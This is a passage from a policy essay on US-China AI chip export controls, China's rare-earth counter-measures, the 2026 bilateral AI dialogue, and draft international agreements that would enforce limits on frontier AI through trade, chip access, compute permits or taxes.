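The November rule also contains a trade threat. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions among the possible consequences. This is a form of linkage: Malaysia, for example, could lose sales of unrelated goods for failing to police its data centres. Such a threat is more likely to work against Malaysia than against China, but it is meant to protect American controls rather than an agreement that Malaysia has joined.

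### Licences in return for revenue

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H20, in return for export licences. The arrangement was legally questionable because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's rated performance, if the government received 25 per cent. A January 2026 rule allowed BIS to consider applications case by case, limited the quantity relative to American sales, and required the chips to be tested in the United States. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so testing them in the United States means importing them on their way to China, and the government can charge an import tariff instead of an export tax. A 25 per cent tariff on a narrow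 group of advanced chips took effect the same month, with exemptions for chips used in American data centres.

A charge of this kind makes the chips more expensive but does not require the buyer to do anything except pay. It also gives the American government a financial reason to keep allowing sales. Although revenue helps keep Europe's carbon charge in place, here it would make a chip ban harder to impose. If Chinese companies bought $10 billion of H200s a year, a ban would cost the Treasury $2.5 billion a year.

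The United States has also used much broader tariffs. In April 2025 its new tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent and China's reached 125 per cent, before both governments cut them in May. In November 2026, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). None of these tariffs penalised conduct on AI safety.

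### China's counter-measures

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors, in August 2023. In December 2024, a day after the new American controls on memory chips, it announced a ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to the United States. It also tightened its checks on graphite exports.

China's share of world production makes some of these restrictions hard to avoid. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites American government estimates that in 2025 China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony.

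China's strongest measure concerned rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and industrial machines. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of them. Carmakers in several countries soon ran short of magnets. The licensing requirement lets the Chinese government slow or stop deliveries to particular buyers without announcing a ban, and buyers must disclose what they will use the material for.

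In October 2025, after the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, China announced much wider rare-earth controls. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks after China's announcement, he and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year, and China suspended the October controls and later the 2024 minerals ban.

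China has kept these controls ready for use. On 24 November 2026 its commerce ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban by only two months, to 27 January 2027. The wider trade truce, which includes tariff relief and the pause on additional rare-earth controls, is due to expire on 10 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that general licensing requirements and a ban on sales to American military users remain in force.

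China's rare-earth controls are the clearest recent example of one leading AI state changing the other's policy through trade. They hurt American industry quickly, China could lift them at once, and it demanded only that Washington relax recent measures. Stopping frontier AI development would have been a much larger demand.

### Did the controls reduce China's access to compute?

The export controls have almost certainly reduced China's supply of advanced AI chips, though it is hard to say by how much. Chinese companies have been unable to buy Nvidia's best chips legally since 2022, and China's own industry has struggled to replace them. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

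Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters found about 75 per cent of their capacity in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The survey covered only part of the world's capacity, and American companies would probably have built more than Chinese ones even without export controls.

**Smuggling.** The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to rely on the central figure. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men with misleading Dell and Supermicro about the destination of servers that contained restricted chips.

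**Remote access.** The same article cites a Reuters review of tender documents that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Reuters could not see private contracts, so there may have been many more. The November 2026 rule has not been in force long enough to show whether it stops the practice.

**Domestic chips.** Sales of the H200 to China have been low even though the United States now licenses them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Beijing had also discouraged companies from buying the H20. Part of China's compute shortage is therefore now its own choice, since its government seems willing to accept worse chips today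 to create customers for Chinese manufacturers.

### Did they slow Chinese models?

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the gap between closed models and open ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download, at four to eight months. The two estimates measure different gaps, but they overlap because many of the best open models are Chinese. Neither covers models released later in 2026.

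These figures are close to the six-month lead that Gan assumes. They do not show how far behind Chinese developers would have been without the controls, and Chinese models also trailed American ones before 2022.

A rough calculation suggests that chip supply only partly explains how far Chinese models lag. If the compute used by frontier developers doubles every six months, a developer with a fifth as much as the leader is 14 months behind in compute. The one-fifth ratio comes from Epoch AI's survey and compares countries' total capacity, which does not determine what a country's best laboratory can use. The average gap between models is only half that lag in compute, so Chinese developers must have made up some of the difference in other ways or concentrated their chips in fewer projects.

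One way for a follower to advance in AI is to learn from the leader. Dodge and Hochberg believe that the Chinese company DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. Publications, recruitment and more efficient training methods can also help. Chip controls do little to prevent this diffusion, and the follower in Gan's model relies mostly on it at first.

The controls may still have slowed China in ways that don't show up when comparing the best models. A company with few chips can train one good model but may be unable to serve many customers or run many experiments at once. These limits would matter more over a long competition than for any single release.

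### Controls for advantage and controls for compliance

The United States intended its chip controls to preserve a lead. Shortly before the first rules, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, argued that the country should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended H20 sales by saying that China would not get America's best, second-best or even third-best products. The H200 is now the most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy under licence, and Bessent described that limit as a firm line.

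Under this policy, China's access to a chip depends on how far the chip lags behind the best American chips. Older chips may become available as newer ones appear, but China cannot get better chips by making its AI development safer.

A control that supports an agreement works differently, because the state that imposes it removes it when the target complies. Gan's figures show why this matters. Suppose a chip ban costs the target 1, whatever else it does:

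| | Payoff from complying | Payoff from a successful breakout | Gain from breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Ban in force either way | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Ban lifted if the target complies | 2.5 | 2.2 | −0.3 |

In the second row the ban makes the target worse off but leaves its temptation unchanged. It has already suffered the penalty and has nothing more to lose by breaking out. In the third row it prefers to comply. (The table extends Gan's example and assumes that the ban follows every breakout.)

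A permanent chip ban can still slow a breakout, but it cannot reward compliance. A government that offers to lift chip controls as a reward has to accept that its rival will get more compute, and it may break its promise if it values its lead more than the agreement. China would have good reason to doubt such an offer from the United States, because American officials have described the controls as a way to stay ahead.

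Exported chips also make a poor reward for cooperation because the buyer keeps them after breaking an agreement. Rented computing is better because the provider can disconnect the customer. BIS now requires a licence for large rentals to Chinese companies. It could in principle approve them on condition that the customer accepts safety tests or limits on training, but the rule's published terms include no such condition.

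### What the United States received for relaxing its controls

American governments have often relaxed the controls, but for other reasons.

| Date | What the United States relaxed | What it wanted in return |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A recent ban on chip-design software | Rare-earth deliveries |
| July 2025 | Controls on the H20 | Rare-earth magnets, according to Lutnick; later, 15 per cent of revenue |
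| November 2025 | The extension of its trade blacklist to subsidiaries | Suspension of China's wider rare-earth controls |
| December 2025 | Controls on the H200 | 25 per cent of sales |

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, came closest to a conditional control. It would have capped chip exports to most countries, with larger quantities for companies and governments that accepted security requirements. Those requirements mainly concerned theft and diversion of chips, and the rule offered China nothing. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and repealed it in the November 2026 rule.

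The United States does not appear to have offered China chips in exchange for restraint on AI, so there is no evidence of how China would respond to such an offer. The rare-earth bargains show only that Washington can give up a chip control when it wants something else badly enough.

### How using a lever weakens it

A cut-off hurts less if the target has another supplier, and a target has more reason to find one if it expects a cut-off. Suppose China could build a domestic chip industry at an extra cost of 30. A cut-off would cost it 100 without that industry and 40 with it. Building the industry is worthwhile only if the chance of a cut-off is above 50 per cent, since it saves 60 and costs 30. Once the United States has cut off supplies, or has changed the rules several times in three years, China may consider that chance much higher. After it has built the industry, the same ban threatens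 it with a loss of 40. (The figures are invented.)

That loss would no longer support an agreement that needed a penalty of, say, 60. China would probably not close the new factories if the United States lifted the ban, so the lever would remain weaker.

China had wanted to produce its own chips since well before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei, and gave Chinese toolmakers customers that foreign suppliers could no longer serve. Lutnick argued that selling the H20 would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Such sales may preserve some leverage, but they also give China more compute immediately. The H200 has drawn few orders, which suggests that the offer may have come too late to restore much dependence.

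The same applies to China's minerals. VOA reports that American officials have repeatedly urged large economies to find other suppliers. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China can probably use the threat a few more times before it loses much of its force. Suspending the controls instead of using them may make the threat last longer.

An AI agreement would work better with a penalty that states had not already used for other purposes. If both governments cut each other off from chips and minerals over the next few years, they will have less left to withdraw when they need to punish a breakout.

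### The AI dialogue of 2026

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during their eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry announced it together with progress on tariff cuts and new trade and investment councils, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it.

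At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the two governments described the outcome in similar terms, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry also used the occasion to call for a central United Nations role in AI governance. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

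The White House announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. A Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue), proposed settling both questions at the next meeting, along with deadlines for reporting and consequences for failing to report. It did not suggest any specific consequences.

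The next exchange was due by November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade-talks mechanism. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In the official Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi proposed more generally that the two countries work together to keep AI under human control.

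No published account describes tariffs, chip licences or mineral exports as conditional on either country's conduct on AI. According to the Greek site InfoCom, the White House listed the AI agreement beside tariff relief on $30 billion of goods in each direction and continuing work on rare-earth shortages, but this does not mean that breaking one agreement suspends another. Bessent went further and said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

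The remote-access rule came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the leaders' consensus, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. A week later the ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban. The AI talks therefore survived a new chip control, at least at first. Having the same officials handle both trade and AI would make it easier to negotiate a link between them later, but a collapse of the trade truce might also end the AI talks.

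Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the AFP news agency that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to hold these discussions. But Chan thought a grand bargain or arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### Can AI cooperation succeed where trade pressure failed?

*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay by Charlie Andrade published by China Focus at the University of California San Diego, argues that economic pressure can sustain international cooperation on frontier AI. Andrade borrows three conditions for successful economic pressure from the political scientist William Norris. The state applying the pressure must need the trade less than the target does, the target must have no good alternative supplier, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept.

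In Andrade's view, American tariffs and export controls met none of them. American chip companies depended on Chinese customers. Importers moved their orders to Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan, so China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024 while total imports kept rising. And China would not accept permanent American dominance of advanced technology.

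This evidence is stronger about tariffs than about chip controls, because importers can replace a furniture factory more easily than Chinese laboratories can replace Nvidia. China's rare-earth controls also seem to have met all three conditions in 2025, which suggests that the framework is sound but that trade pressure sometimes works.

Andrade thinks AI is easier to govern because only about two dozen laboratories in the two countries work at the frontier, and most have close ties to their governments. The essay proposes an incident hotline, common methods for measuring dangerous capabilities, and tests before release. The tests would ensure that models do not cross three red lines, which are improving themselves without human approval, helping design weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out cyberattacks on their own. Andrade expects the opportunity to close as AI companies expand abroad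 and powerful open models spread.

Having few laboratories helps a government control its companies and helps inspectors find large projects, but it does not reduce the government's own temptation to cheat. A hotline may need no penalty because both sides want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, though a government could still hide an embarrassing failure. The red line on self-improvement is harder to sustain. If self-improving AI offered a decisive lead, a government might secretly allow it unless shared concern about accidents outweighed that advantage.

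Dodge and Hochberg argue in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy that China would exploit any AI treaty. They say China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to prevent their enforcement. They expect that American companies would obey an AI treaty because American courts would enforce it, whereas the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. They add that China is behind in AI and would gain if only the United States slowed down.

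The last argument depends on the first. If both countries kept to a pause, the gap between them would stay roughly the same, and China would gain on the United States only by cheating or by preparing to leave. The concern about enforcement is more serious, since a government that controls its courts can shield a secret project from them. But the American system does not guarantee compliance either. Courts could not stop the United States from leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran while Iran was complying.

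Dodge and Hochberg also argue that verification is close to impossible, because the same model can draft a legal document and a cyberattack, and because chips, model weights and engineers are hard to inspect or cap. This is a good objection to rules about how people use AI, but a weaker one to limits on large training runs, which require many chips in places that inspectors may be able to find. Their own proposal needs similar information, because denying China new chips, cloud access and chips already in use requires knowing where the chips are and who is using them.

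Germany rearmed between the world wars in violation of the Treaty of Versailles. Other governments knew but lacked the will to act. This example is a reason to worry more about whether states will carry out their penalties than about whether they can detect a breach.

Neither side in this dispute proposes using trade levers to hold China to an agreement. Andrade expects shared danger to sustain cooperation, and Dodge and Hochberg would keep the controls whatever China promised. Their article cites independent estimates that U.S. and allied control over the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. According to a footnote, an AI model largely wrote the part of the article that reports these estimates, and the works cited for them date from 2022 to 2024. If the estimates are about right, the United States and its allies would have a limited time in which to exchange their controls for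 Chinese restraint, and they would miss that chance if they followed a policy of permanent denial.

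## Draft AI agreements that rely on trade, taxes or chips

Researchers and campaigners have written detailed proposals for enforcing an AI agreement, but no government has adopted one. The drafts differ mainly in who would put pressure on whom. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want the United States and China to ban superintelligence together and bring in all other countries. The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI want smaller countries, often called middle powers, to put pressure on the United States and China. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes selling advanced chips only to states that regulate frontier AI.

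Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023 that states with certified AI rules stop importing from states without them. Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes rationing large training runs with tradable permits. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes Plan A, a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040.

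| Draft | Lever | Target | Trigger | Who decides | Reward for joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Chip export controls, import bans, sanctions, finally force | Outsiders and violators | Staying out, or evidence of work towards superintelligence | The US and China by consensus, though any member may act alone | Chips, supervised compute, technical help |
| Middle-power agreement | Trade restrictions that rise to a full embargo | Mainly the US and China | Crossing red lines in AI research | Members, under penalties fixed in advance | Trade with members, shared defence against retaliation |
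| Secure Chips Agreement | Refusal of advanced chips | States without approved AI rules | Failing an international agency's checks | Chip-producing states | Advanced chips |
| Jurisdictional certification | Import bans | Uncertified states | Lacking a certificate | An international certifying body | Access to members' markets |
| Compute permits | A cap and a price on large training runs | Developers | Starting a large run | A regulator, using independent evaluations | Auction revenue for poorer countries |
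| Plan A | Chip tracking and open research | The US and China first | Turning a data centre to a secret project | Each government at home, with others checking | Access to research and time to catch up |

### A ban led by the two leading states

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a treaty limit on compute before MIRI's draft did. It called for a worldwide moratorium, using principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, adds a fuller set of economic levers, most of which depend on control of chips.

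Within 120 days, members would declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and open it to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Members could buy chips from each other fairly freely. They would need special approval to buy chip-making machines, even from each other, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor machines.

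MIRI also suggests that members ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement, so that firms in those countries cannot undercut members' firms by skimping on safety. Such a ban would probably need an exception under WTO rules. Countries that join could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer ones would get help paying for monitoring.

Most countries that stayed out of the agreement would lose heavily, because they have few advanced chips, cannot make their own and would find it hard to buy more. A state that already had a large stock could still use it, so MIRI considers it vital that every such state join.

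Violators would first face trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans. If these measures failed, or in an emergency, members could sabotage or seize chips and, as a last resort, attack data centres. Scher and colleagues do not say how large the trade penalties should be, so it is unclear whether they could outweigh the gain from a breakout.

The procedure is much faster than the WTO's. An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the agreement's executive council ordered an inspection, the government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

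But the United States and China would be the council's first members, and it could act only by consensus. Either could block an inspection of its own sites or a call for sanctions against itself, much as it can in the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues give each country two ways around the other's veto. Both would run their own intelligence-based checks, with access to everything the inspectors learn. Any member with credible evidence could also act alone, and the council would review its action afterwards. Enforcement between the two countries would therefore still depend on whether the injured state was willing to punish the other.

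Scher and colleagues expect that willingness to come from fear of extinction, and acknowledge that governments are not yet afraid enough. A government that did fear extinction would also be less tempted to break out. The difficult case is when only one of the two governments fears it.

The draft is stricter about lawful exit than most treaties. A departing state would have 12 months to help dismantle or disable its large chip clusters, and other members could still act against it if it later pursued superintelligence. A state that intended to race would have little reason to comply, so the clause would mainly give the others early warning and a legal basis for responding.

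### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield asks less of states. They could keep training frontier models if their rules met standards set by a new international AI agency, which would also check compliance. Chip producers would refuse large orders of the most advanced chips from states that did not comply, and could resume sales once they did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar rule for nuclear material.

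Belfield would start with a register of chips, which might need reports from only six companies. Audits would follow, then security features on the chips, and finally the condition that buyers regulate AI safely. The restriction would be narrow because the most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

Unlike American export controls, the agreement would offer China access to American chips. That offer has lost some of its value since Belfield proposed it in 2024, because Beijing now discourages some purchases of these chips.

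Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip production, that countries might resent a division between those that may buy chips and those that may not, and that China might see the agreement as hostile. Belfield replies that existing export controls already encourage smuggling and domestic production, but that smuggling has been small in scale and domestic replacements are years or decades away. Belfield also argues that the agreement would treat China better than a ban that China has no way to end.

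Belfield thinks stockpiling chips before breaking the rules would not help a state for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. That is true while other countries keep advancing. If compute at the frontier doubles every six months, a country that starts level with the leader and then buys no more chips has a sixteenth of the leader's compute after two years. In a pause, however, the leader's models stop improving, so old chips remain useful to a country that wants to overtake them. Refusing to sell new chips is therefore better suited to enforcing safety standards than to enforcing a pause.

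The penalty also takes months to have much effect. Chip producers might be willing to impose it to keep their own regulated companies from losing business to what Belfield calls a "compute haven". They would still lose sales, and the loss would be large if the offender were China.

### Closing markets to uncertified states

Trager and co-authors propose certifying whole states rather than individual companies. A state that kept importing from uncertified states could lose its own certificate, which gives it a reason to restrict that trade. Ordinary trade sanctions often give importing states no such reason. The incentive is strong once most large markets have joined, but when few have, a state might prefer to lose its certificate and keep trading.

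The size of the penalty depends on what the ban covers. A ban on AI services would hurt only countries that export them. Trager and co-authors would extend the ban to goods whose supply chains involve AI, which could cover most manufactured goods as companies use AI more widely. But a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a machine part whether an engineer designed it with an uncertified model, so governments would need paperwork that exporters could falsify.

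Certification would also be slow, since an agency would have to review a state's laws and give it time to correct them. Certification looks more useful for persuading a small country to regulate its AI companies than for stopping a breakout. It would be hardest to use against the United States, because many certified states depend on American AI services and would have to give them up.

### Pressure from the middle powers

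Middle powers have a reason to act without waiting for the United States and China, because they cannot win a race to superintelligence but would suffer from a catastrophe or one country's dominance. The Conjecture and ControlAI draft would let them restrict exports of AI hardware and software, and imports of AI services from non-members. If a country crossed agreed red lines in AI research, members would add targeted sanctions, then impose broad embargoes, and finally cut all economic ties. Members would also recognise a right to use force in extreme cases.

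The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. Until then, no country would have to impose sanctions, which protects the first countries to sign. The population condition is harder to meet. A fifth of the world is about 1.6 billion people, and the European Union, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Canada together have fewer than 800 million, so India or several other large developing countries would have to join.

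The coalition could do serious damage if it included the countries that make lithography machines, memory and advanced chips. Its drafters hope that one superpower would eventually join and put pressure on the other, but they admit that even complete economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is close. The sanctions would therefore have to work before the United States or China saw a breakout as worth almost any sacrifice.

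**American retaliation.** Washington could press members one at a time. Suppose ten countries have joined and a country that leaves loses trade worth 1 with each remaining member. Leaving costs the first country 9. If the United States threatens it with tariffs that would cost 7, it stays. But if three members leave anyway, leaving costs each of the remaining seven only 6, and all of them now prefer to go. (The figures are invented.)

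The drafters acknowledge that their first version does not solve this problem. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, but the example shows why those penalties would be least reliable when the coalition most needed them. They also argue that a government would resist American pressure if it believed that superintelligence would at best leave its country under another state's control. That belief might be enough for a few governments, but it is a lot to expect it to hold countries with a fifth of the world's people in the coalition, especially through several elections.

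Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the draft an honest account of what it would take to stop the superpowers, but thinks countries would refuse to join because it offers no way to back down and defecting would bring large rewards. He recommends that middle powers invest in resilience and economic strength instead. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that middle powers need enough bargaining power to avoid subordination, but should not cut valuable partnerships. Either course would give them more leverage later, though perhaps too late to affect how the first superintelligent systems are built.

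### Plan A and the terms for China

The AI Futures Project's plan starts with a deal between the two superpowers. According to Rodriguez and Cox, other countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain would eventually join. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the others would check on those companies. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a timetable in which AI advances quickly in the early 2030s, then pauses mid-decade at about the level of a human genius while researchers work on safety.

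Plan A relies less on punishment than the other drafts. It is meant to make a breakout fail, so that neither country has much to gain from trying. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. They estimate that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that verification would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips would be too small to keep up with the open ones.

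The comparison with the open projects is reassuring only while they are advancing. During the planned pause, a small secret project would just have to overtake a model that had stopped improving, so its size would matter less than how long it went undetected.

The equipment may also take longer to develop than planned. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* allows one to two years to develop the verification technology. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for chip security features that could withstand a capable government's secret attempts to break them. Until those features are ready, they propose keeping inspectors on site or turning the chips off.

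Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification does not settle who gains from the deal. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which makes it attractive in Beijing and probably unacceptable in Washington. An agreement that preserved a large American lead would probably be unacceptable in Beijing.

Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that the AI Futures Project would let others catch up because it wants to prevent both loss of human control and control of superintelligence by a small group of officials or executives. But an even balance can be harder to police because, in Gan's model of a pause between equals, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. Sharing algorithms, which cannot be undone, may make China more willing to sign but leave less time to respond if either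 country cheats.

### Whether governments would control their own companies

Plan A, certification and the Secure Chips Agreement all depend on national regulators. Chinese regulators have limited independence from the Communist Party, and local officials benefit when companies in their areas grow. During China's 2013 to 2017 clean-air campaign, some local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and switched off monitors to protect their industries. Enforcement improved after the central government sent its own inspectors.

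An AI company that brought investment and prestige to a province might get similar protection, even if Beijing wanted to comply. Rules that depend on an independent regulator would then fail without the national government deciding to break them.

In China's civil nuclear industry, regulators are not independent of the government, but they are technically competent and work alongside international inspectors. An AI agreement could copy this arrangement and give inspectors direct access to data centres. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues does this, and also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. These measures would help against local officials who ignored Beijing, but if Beijing or Washington itself wanted to cheat, other countries would have to rely on their own intelligence and penalties.

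Inspection has critics in the West as well. Some readers of Plan A objected that tracking every AI chip would create a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers that the aim is to let the United States and China know where the chips are, so neither can break the deal. Governments already watch some industries closely. Scher and colleagues note, for example, that the American nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at every commercial power plant.

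Besides tracking chips, their own draft would restrict research and have governments interview researchers. They accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more, since perhaps one to ten people would control the result. That comparison is hard to test, and even if it is right, there should still be limits on what inspectors may collect.

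### A permit for large training runs

Christoph proposes a market in compute permits, modelled on the European carbon market, where covered emissions have fallen by about 47 per cent since 2005. A regulator would set the total compute available for high-risk training runs and sell permits for it. Developers could trade the permits, so the compute would go to whoever valued it most.

Each developer would need more or fewer permits depending on how safe independent evaluators judged its work to be. Suppose two companies each want 100 units of compute and a permit costs $1 million. The safer company has a risk weight of 0.8 and pays $80 million. The other has a weight of 1.5 and pays $150 million. If the second company can bring its weight down to 1 by spending $40 million on safeguards, it saves $50 million on permits and comes out ahead. (The figures are invented.)

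Weights below 1 loosen the cap. With 1,000 permits, companies with a weight of 0.8 could use 1,250 units of compute. This may be acceptable if the aim is safer development, but in a pause agreement the weight should never fall below 1.

Trade in permits between countries is a bigger difficulty. It matters little which country buys a carbon permit, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it. But the buyer's country matters a great deal for frontier AI, because if American companies bought most of China's permits, the United States would pull ahead even though the agreed total stayed the same. Rival governments would probably insist on separate national limits and allow trade only within each country or between allies.

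Countries would also need to agree on who sets the risk weights. A government that gave its own companies a weight of 0.5 instead of 1 would halve the number of permits they had to buy. Christoph suggests that countries recognise each other's audits, but this would work only if they trust the auditors. He also acknowledges that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold, and that monitoring could become a tool of state surveillance.

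### How a compute tax would cross borders

A tax would set the price of compute and let companies choose how much to use. A pause depends on limiting that quantity, so permits, which fix it directly and leave the price to the market, suit a pause better. A tax might be simpler if the aim is to raise money or discourage the largest projects. None of the drafts sets out an international compute tax in detail, but general tax principles suggest the main design choices.

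Governments could tax chips when they leave the factory, chips installed in data centres, or the computing that companies use for large training runs. A tax at the factory would be easiest to collect, because few factories make advanced chips, but it would miss the chips already in use. A yearly charge on installed chips would cover those too, if inspectors could find them. Taxing only large training runs would exempt hospitals and other ordinary users, but tax officials would need to know what each data centre was using its chips for.

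Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of AI capability by two-thirds each year. A tax per unit of compute would then have to triple every year to keep the tax on that capability constant, and would be 27 times as high after three years. Ordinary users would face the same increase unless the tax applied only to frontier training.

If the country hosting the data centre keeps the tax revenue, it has a reason to collect the tax, but it can also refund developers in proportion to the compute they use, which cancels the incentive to use less. If the money goes to an international fund, governments cannot refund it so easily, but they have less reason to report every chip. A compromise would let the host country keep part of the revenue and send the rest to a fund, with international auditors checking for refunds.

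A data centre with 100,000 chips could save $300 million a year by moving to a country without an annual charge of $3,000 per chip. Its customers might barely notice, because they reach it over the internet. A tax collected at the chip factory avoids this problem because the company pays it before deciding where to put the chip. Alternatively, the developer's home country could tax the computing that the developer buys abroad. If that country did not collect the tax, other countries could do so under a backup rule like the one in the global minimum tax. The agreement could also deny new chips to countries that refused to collect the tax, as Belfield proposes for compute havens.

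A permit price, like a tax, would do little to stop a government that wanted a breakout, because the government would be paying itself. Both would work better on private companies whose governments also wanted to restrain them.

### Sharing revenue and compute

Payments between countries might make it easier for lagging states to accept an agreement. Christoph proposes spending permit revenue on audits and AI infrastructure in countries that lack them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members of the executive council would fund the inspection system, so at first the United States and China would pay for all of it.

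These payments share risk only if they depend on who turns out to do well. A state that expected a lasting lead would not be moved by the hope of future help, so it would need another reason to pay, such as access to another country's chip factories or a lower risk of catastrophe.

A payment between countries can shift some of the temptation to break out from the recipient to the payer. In Gan's figures, each country gains 0.7 by breaking out. If one pays the other 0.3 for as long as the recipient complies, the recipient's temptation falls to 0.4, but the payer's rises to 1.0.

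A payment can work if the two countries see the danger differently. Suppose the payer believes that a lone breakout has a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, instead of 20 per cent. A breakout is then worth only 1.7 to it, while complying is still worth 2.5. It could pay the other country 0.7, enough to remove the temptation to break out, and keep 1.8, which is still more than it would get from a breakout. The more worried state can therefore buy restraint from the less worried one, though the payment would be very large by the standards of Gan's example. These calculations extend that example and do not appear in the paper.

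What countries share also affects whether the promise lasts:

| Form of sharing | Can the provider stop it after a breach? | Could it help the recipient break out? |
|---|---|---|
| Money from taxes or permits | Future payments only | Yes, if the recipient spends it on AI |
| Rented compute | Yes, within hours or days | Little, if the provider checks its use |
| Exported chips | Future sales only, unless the chips carry a lock | Yes |
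| Algorithms | No | Yes |

Rented compute again looks like the best reward, but the recipient would have to trust the provider not to cut off access for unrelated reasons. American conduct on chip exports gives it some reason to doubt this. Jointly controlled data centres in a third country might reassure both sides.

The revenue may also be smaller than hoped. A ban on frontier training would leave none to tax, so governments that want a pause to pay for itself would have to tax AI products or the use of existing models.

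### What inspectors can find

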